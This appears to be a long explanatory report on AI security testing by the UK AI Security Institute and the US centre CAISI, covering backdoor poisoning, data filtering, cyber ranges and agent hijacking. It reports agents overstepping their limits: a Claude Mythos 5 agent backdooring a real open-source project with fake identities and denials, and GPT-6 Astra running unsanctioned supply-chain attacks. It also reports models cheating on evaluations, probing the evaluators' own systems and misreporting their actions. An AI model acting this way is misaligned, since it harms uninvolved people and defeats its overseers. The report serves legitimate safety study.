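A backdoor like this is a serious problem for red teams because a tester who doesn't know the trigger could run many ordinary tests and find nothing wrong. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests, and it usually did so even when the researchers used a similar phrase.

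The study leaves open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic stresses that these were simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour, and a more complicated one, such as making an agent steal files in certain situations, might need many more examples. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data.

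That last step may be feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls for more work on defences. Developers should probably not rely on the size of their datasets for protection.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that a model never learns it, rather than making the model unlearn it after training. This safeguard is especially attractive for open-weight models.

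Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the institute, tested the idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered the training data to remove text about biology that could be used for harm. This left the models with little knowledge of these subjects and didn't reduce their general abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens, meant to restore the knowledge. The University of Oxford (2025) described the method as over ten times more effective than earlier ones.

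This is less protection than it sounds, because computing is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one retraining run of this kind costs about $50, if the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the institute, tested the same safeguard on models that work with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists can write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, and biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations, among other tasks. Developers usually release these models openly. The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models, already leave data on many viruses out of training as a precaution.

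The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on a full set of proteins and some on filtered sets. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at working with those proteins and barely affected their performance on others. The effect was larger in bigger models. One test measured how well the models' predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost the same amount.

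The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses, which the average doesn't show. In the largest model, performance on the mutation test clearly fell only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Filtering had the greatest effect where the unfiltered model predicted well, so there may have been little ability to remove in other families. Still, a developer can't assume a filter protects equally against every virus it covers.

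The safeguard was also cheap to undo. When the researchers retrained the filtered models on the missing sequences, the models regained almost all of their performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. That seems optimistic, because even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $8,000.

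Models learned little about a family of viruses when their training data left it out, even if the data covered other viruses. Controlling access to new data on dangerous viruses might therefore limit what people can train models to do. Such controls would help less with data that is already public, which includes most of the data that matters for today's protein models.

The results have important limits. The team trained each model only once and used a single design, ESM-2, which is relatively weak on viral proteins. The tests measure skill at working with viral proteins, and nobody has established how that relates to the ability to cause harm.

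Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to restrict who can use such models. This works only if outsiders can't easily build their own, so a separate AI Security Institute study, published in October 2026, tested whether AI coding agents can recreate biological tools from limited published information.

### Inspect

The institute keeps many of its test questions secret, but in April 2024 it released Inspect, the program it uses to evaluate language models, as open source.

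An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset holds the questions or tasks and the correct answers or other criteria for success. A solver controls how the model attempts each one, such as through a single prompt, a long conversation or a loop in which an agent uses tools. A scorer then grades the result by comparing it with the answer, running a program or asking another model to judge it. Researchers can change one thing at a time, for example by giving the same tasks to a new model or trying a stronger attack on the same requests.

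The institute has since added to the software. Inspect Evals provides ready-made tests, Inspect Scout helps researchers search transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and ControlArena is for experiments on AI control. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit runs agents in isolated environments. Good isolation matters to the institute because in 2026 agents in one of its own hacking tests took action against real people and organisations.

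Beaumont says governments, companies and academics use these tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AI safety non-profits do too. For example, METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect.

Shared software makes results easier to compare, because the program around a model can greatly change its score. In one of the institute's hacking tests, a better set-up raised a model's score by nearly ten percentage points. If two groups use the same set-up, a difference between their scores is more likely to come from the models. Outsiders can also rerun a published test to look for mistakes.

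## What have the UK institute's tests of AI agents shown?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built the network to measure what AI agents can do with their safeguards off. Three months later, agents in a similar test began attacking real people.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

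The institute's simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, like those in Stanford's Cybench, in which the agent has to find a hidden string called the flag. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

These puzzles leave out much of what makes a real break-in difficult. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes them as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. An intruder in a company's network has to find a weak machine, steal login details, use them to reach the next machine and decide where to go from there. One mistake can end the attack. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and couldn't retry any, it would complete the attack about 19% of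 the time.

The institute therefore started building its own cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck.

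AISI called The Last Ones a "small, weakly defended network", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports, and its designers had planted a route through it. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious programs, but no planted route. An agent starts with a connection to the network and no login details, and has to take control of the Windows systems in the research section. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

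Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the institute's hardened cyber range, a cybersecurity simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* report the results, which the institute published on December 1.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
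|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models had to do some original security research to get through. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

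The result has two main limits. A mistake in the range's router let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, so the test shows little about whether they could get in from outside. The range also had no security team, whereas a real one might notice an intruder during 15 hours of work and respond. In addition, the network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which Help Net Security notes is unusual for a company today.

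Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the lack of a security team in the test should not much reassure a company whose network nobody monitors at night. AISI says that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could improve these results.

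Criminals can't easily get the Astra models without safeguards, but they may soon have open-weight models that are as capable. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In the institute's joint test with the US centre, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed worse than the leading American closed models. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra by the spring of 2027.

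### How often agents cheat

An agent can also get a high score by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as an action that is outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, and that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. These tasks require hacking, so the rules limit what the agent may hack. It may attack the target but not, for example, the computer that runs the test.

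All five models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, and the institute thinks how a developer trains a model has a large effect.

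These figures are lower bounds because another language model counted the cheating and may have missed some. It read the full record of each run and labelled any cheating it found. The researchers revised it several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases they had found by hand.

Successful cheating inflates a capability score because the scoring program checks only whether the flag is correct. For example, an agent that properly solves 40% of the tasks and gets the flag by cheating in another 5% would score 45%. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to prevent this, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published results, though it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers failed to recognise.

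Evaluators could not rely on asking the models whether they had cheated, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some called it allowed. Reading their chains of thought didn't help much either. GPT-5.6 Sol's contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

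In one case in the study, a set-up error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. The case should have worried the institute more than it did. The institute tightened its security but kept giving agents open internet access in its cyber ranges. It published the study on July 21, four days before agents in one of those ranges started attacking strangers.

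### The incident of July 2026

The attacks happened during a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, in which AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

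An agent running Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise after failing to find a way through its range. Coincidental matches between names led it to two developers unconnected to the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install updates to software that one of them maintained. It then tried to add malicious code to that software, a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a product they trust.

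The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to add a backdoor to the project. It submitted the malicious code with a real bug fix and used fake identities to press for approval. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and vouched for itself from a second account. The maintainer refused the code.

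The agent also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, a form of agent hijacking. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found these messages and reused the accounts it had left behind.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. The institute also stopped related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The warning came late, from general network monitoring, because the institute was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

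AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models. As The Hacker News points out, the institute hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions. Some agents also built on what earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent.

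AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier the same month, AISI's agents never tried to break out of their isolated environment. They didn't need to, because AISI had given them the internet access they used.

A set-up error probably contributed. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could only solve the task by going beyond its scope. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had all the instructions they needed and behaved the same way. AISI also acknowledges that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

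The institute announced three changes in August. It would tighten control of internet access and require staff to justify any use of it, monitor evaluations in real time to block out-of-scope actions, and design each test on the assumption that the agent might exceed its instructions. As part of the last change, it would check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and planned an independent review by METR.

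On October 1, the AI Security Institute published an update on the security changes it had made and its remaining work. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute had decided to run future evaluations without internet access, which goes further than the August plan.

### Why Mythos 5 kept going

The August report left open whether Mythos 5 had understood that its victims were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it was doing roughly what the institute had asked. The institute and Anthropic investigated this and published their analyses on October 23.

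AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

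When the model continued, it often reasoned, wrongly, that the target was simulated. It never used a false argument to conclude that a target was real. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it continue the task. Mythos 5 did this more often than Anthropic's less capable models.

The one-sided errors could have a more innocent explanation. Nearly every target in a hacking test is simulated, so a model that expected this would also make mistakes in only one direction. It might even take the edited summary for part of the simulation. That explanation doesn't fit so well with the runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that an attack would be harmful and went ahead anyway.

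Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the model as well as the situation. But the 83% applies only to runs that reach that point, and most of the July runs never came close to it.

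The faulty reasoning may be a bigger problem than the attack for anyone who monitors agents. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought could allow a harmful action if it is described there as a harmless step in an exercise. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged this behaviour immediately.

### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

AISI also used what it had learned from earlier incidents to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The institute put the model in a sealed environment with a simulated internet and turned off the model's cyber filters. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task and had to decide what to do next.

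GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. After the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

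Unlike the two older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. This behaviour is hard to interpret because asking was the right thing to do, and a person might have said no.

A simulation lets testers watch an attack through to the end without hurting anyone, and repeat it enough times to measure how often the model attacks. The GPT-6 Astra test shows that the model can plan and complete this kind of attack and will sometimes do so without being asked, but not that it would attack people it believed to be real. AISI considers this the main limitation of the results. A model that notices the simulation might attack more freely because nothing is at stake, or behave better because it suspects a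 test, so the rate outside a simulation could be higher or lower than 29.2%.

The rate also depends on how the simulated people behave. An attack succeeded only if a reviewer approved the malicious code, which the real maintainer in July refused to do. More suspicious reviewers would have lowered the rate even if the model had behaved the same way. Comparing models in the same simulation partly avoids this problem. But completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to a difference in ability.

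OpenAI's own alignment tests gave a more favourable result, with GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings could both be right, because a model can break fewer rules on average and still do worse in one situation. AISI chose a situation in which earlier models had gone wrong, so its test is good for finding a known kind of failure again. AISI says that how to spot new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

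### Running the tests safely

Testers can leave an agent connected to the internet by mistake. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In a similar test by the security company Irregular, the name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Both cases were arguably worse than AISI's because the agents had been given false information about their environment.

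Testers therefore have to attack their own containment before putting an agent inside it. Three US government bodies, including the standards agency's AI testing centre, recommended this in October 2026 as one of ten voluntary practices, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also advised testers to allow only approved network connections and to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They recommended that testers have rules for shutting agents down when a monitor fails, and check that monitors and shutdown switches work before restarting.

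In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent isolated in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and had reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers had already taken steps to prevent this. An agent that later got online could use such information to choose its targets.

Clear instructions help, but the GPT-6 Astra results show that they can't replace technical barriers. The results also suggest that unattended tests could easily be improved by automatically refusing any request from an agent to attack something outside its scope.

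Good records matter when something goes wrong. AISI could reconstruct the July attacks because it had kept the agents' transcripts. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, two of the organisations that the company managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusion until it told them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to find out months later whether a newly discovered set-up error affected its tests.

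Under stricter isolation, an agent can't download tools, so it may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. The Zero Energy results suggest that this drawback is tolerable, since the two Astra models built what they needed with the internet off. The institute again made a set-up error in that test, in the router, but this time the agents couldn't reach anyone outside.

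## What did the US government's testing centre find, and why did it stop publishing?

The UK institute's American counterpart is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. In January 2025, its staff showed that attacks designed for a particular model could easily hijack it, even though it had looked resistant. They later published detailed comparisons of Chinese and American models. By November 2026, the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

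### Three names in three years

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute also drafted guidelines to help developers manage the risk of misuse and, according to NIST, ran a joint test with its UK counterpart.

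In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* notes that the centre's duties hardly changed. It would still test models for weaknesses, make voluntary agreements with companies and work with them on voluntary standards.

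President Trump's AI Action Plan changed CAISI's work more than the new name did. The plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. It also told CAISI to assess how widely people were adopting foreign models, how the US stood in international competition, and whether rival countries could use their models to spread influence or exploit security flaws.

By October 2026, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name seems to have been mostly a change of vocabulary. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, last updated September 30, 2026) lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, which is ordinary work for a standards agency. Control of the centre also changed that year, which was more important.

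### Attacks made for one model

The hijacking study dates from January 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's set of simulated workplaces in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. They tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks.

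The team first spent several days improving the benchmark. It fixed bugs, connected AgentDojo to the UK institute's Inspect software and added attacker's tasks for three kinds of harm that the benchmark had left out. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes them:

- **Running the attacker's program.** The agent had a command line on a simulated user's computer, and the attacker wanted it to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An attacker who achieves this can go on to an ordinary cyberattack.
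- **Stealing data in bulk.** The attacker wanted the agent to send out large amounts of the user's data, such as every file in the user's cloud storage.
- **Automated phishing.** The agent was supposed to email everyone the user had a meeting with, addressing each person individually and including a link that an attacker could control.

The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three areas. The team published its additions so that others could use them.

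Staff from the US and UK institutes then worked together as a red team to find new attacks on this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from Workspace, AgentDojo's email and calendar environment. They then measured the success rate on other Workspace tasks they had set aside, to check that the attacks didn't work only on the requests they were tuned to. A real attacker who plants a message in someone's inbox usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do next.

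The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had developed them only for Workspace. This suggests an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

These rates are out of date, since the model is now several generations old. Comparing them is still useful because both tests used the same model. Anthropic had made the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, but this gave little protection against attacks designed for the new model. The US study covered only one model, but Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in published defences later that year.

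### What 25 attempts reveal

The team also looked separately at five of the attacker's tasks: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, sending out a security code, sending personalised phishing emails, and carrying out a ransom scheme. For the ransom scheme, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and the sent email, and then send the user a demand for money.

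The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but this is a poor guide to risk because it gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. The malicious program was especially worrying because that attack often worked and could lead to many others. The ransom scheme had a low success rate, but even an occasional success could do serious damage.

AgentDojo normally tries each attack once. A model may respond differently to the same text each time, so an attacker who fails can try again. When the team made 25 attempts at each task, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

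That is a large increase, but if every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been 1 − 0.43^25, or almost exactly 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty. The table gives two invented sets of success rates that would produce the observed averages.

| Success rates on one attempt | Average after one attempt | Average after 25 attempts |
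|---|---|---|
| All five tasks at 57% | 57% | Almost 100% |
| Four tasks at 71%, one at 0% | 57% | 80% |
| Three tasks at 93%, two at 2.7% | 57% | 80% |

The last two rows look the same on average but call for different responses. In one, the model reliably resists one attack, and more attempts won't help the attacker. In the other, the model looks nearly safe against two attacks, but each has about a 50% chance of working within 25 attempts. A developer needs the rates for individual tasks to tell these cases apart. Some of the difference in difficulty could also lie within a single task, if the same hidden instruction works with one user request but never with another.

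Repeated attempts matter most when they take the attacker little effort. Sending 25 emails is easy, although each one gives a filter or a person another chance to notice the attack.

The centre continued to work on agents after this study. According to CAISI's research blog, it described in December 2025 how models cheat in tests, including lessons from using AI to search transcripts, and it has also written about attack competitions. In January 2026, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers how to measure and reduce agents' security risks. It covered attacks through hidden instructions or poisoned data, planted backdoors, and models that misbehave even though nobody has tampered with them.

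### DeepSeek

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other government agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on nearly every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

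DeepSeek did much worse on security. Agents using R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 96% compared with 8%.

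When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is good evidence that DeepSeek put much less effort into refusal training or did it much less well. It doesn't show that the American models would resist a determined expert, since the UK institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested.

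The jailbreak result matters less when a criminal runs the model himself, since he can remove its safeguards. The hijacking result is a strong reason for a company that lets an agent read its email to choose another model or give the agent fewer permissions.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim is much broader than the evidence, which covers three models from one Chinese company.

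### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI published two more assessments of Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

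To compare models that have attempted different tasks, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which examiners use for school tests. The method jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91%.

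The US centre and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on July 23, one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. They used ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's web engine, and The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network. CAISI (2026) gives most of the figures below. The American models' average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which says the assessment didn't name those models.

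| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any command | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but it completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network, whereas CAISI had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure the same abilities. Anyone with enough computing power can also run an open-weight model as often as they like, so the averages are less reassuring than they look. But success on such a weakly defended network doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

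CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The estimates for the other models came from more tasks and covered more kinds of hacking.

### Does the centre single out Chinese models?

The US government tells CAISI to publish on Chinese models, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five CAISI reports on them between January 2025 and August 2026. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A Chinese developer could fairly object that CAISI tests American models mostly in private but exposes the weaknesses of their Chinese competitors in public. Lutnick's comments make it harder to dismiss that objection as a misunderstanding.

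In the article, a former State Department official defends publishing more about Chinese models, mainly because American developers already run rigorous tests and publish long accounts of them, while Chinese developers do neither. Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from the UK institute, which had published only about American systems until 2026. The official argues that more tests with allied governments would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss any restrictions as protectionism.

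This is a reasonable defence of testing Chinese models, but it doesn't justify publishing less about American ones, because a company's own account of its model can't replace an outside test. Selective publication doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, and the relatively good result for GLM-5.2 is some evidence that CAISI reports findings that don't suit the government's message. But the public learns much less about the models most Americans use.

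Political control over what the centre published also began before 2026. The same official says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do.

### From new agreements to silence

The White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

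In May the centre still seemed to be growing. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The announcement of the new agreements disappeared from the government's website later that month.

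On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency, an electronic intelligence agency, a leading role in testing AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), agencies had until August 1 to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order called for companies to submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order ruled out requiring a licence or advance approval.

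The instruction to stop publishing came within about a week. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, cites unnamed people who said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the government carried out the order. The same people said White House officials had also told the centre to take down the May announcement. CAISI continued to test models internally.

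Despite the halt, the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. The administration may therefore have wanted to stop only reports on American models. This is a guess, but it fits the Action Plan's instructions.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman took over, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

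### The arguments over secrecy

The administration has said little in public about why it stopped the reports. A White House spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI plans and working closely together. The newspaper's sources give two explanations. One is that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in testing, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. The other, held by some officials, is that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more control. Those officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

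It can be sensible to keep some results secret, because a detailed public account of which model is best at a particular kind of attack could help a criminal choose one, and testers may need classified information about real attackers. But this doesn't require stopping public reports altogether. The UK institute keeps its most sensitive tasks secret and still publishes how well models do on them.

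Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether testing affects the government's decisions. In the summer of 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on what happened. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

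On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy, arguing that sudden restrictions decided in secret could drive customers to Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By then the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework but had not made its contents public. The administration later agreed to release documents after the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for them, but then declined to release key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

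### Closer to the White House

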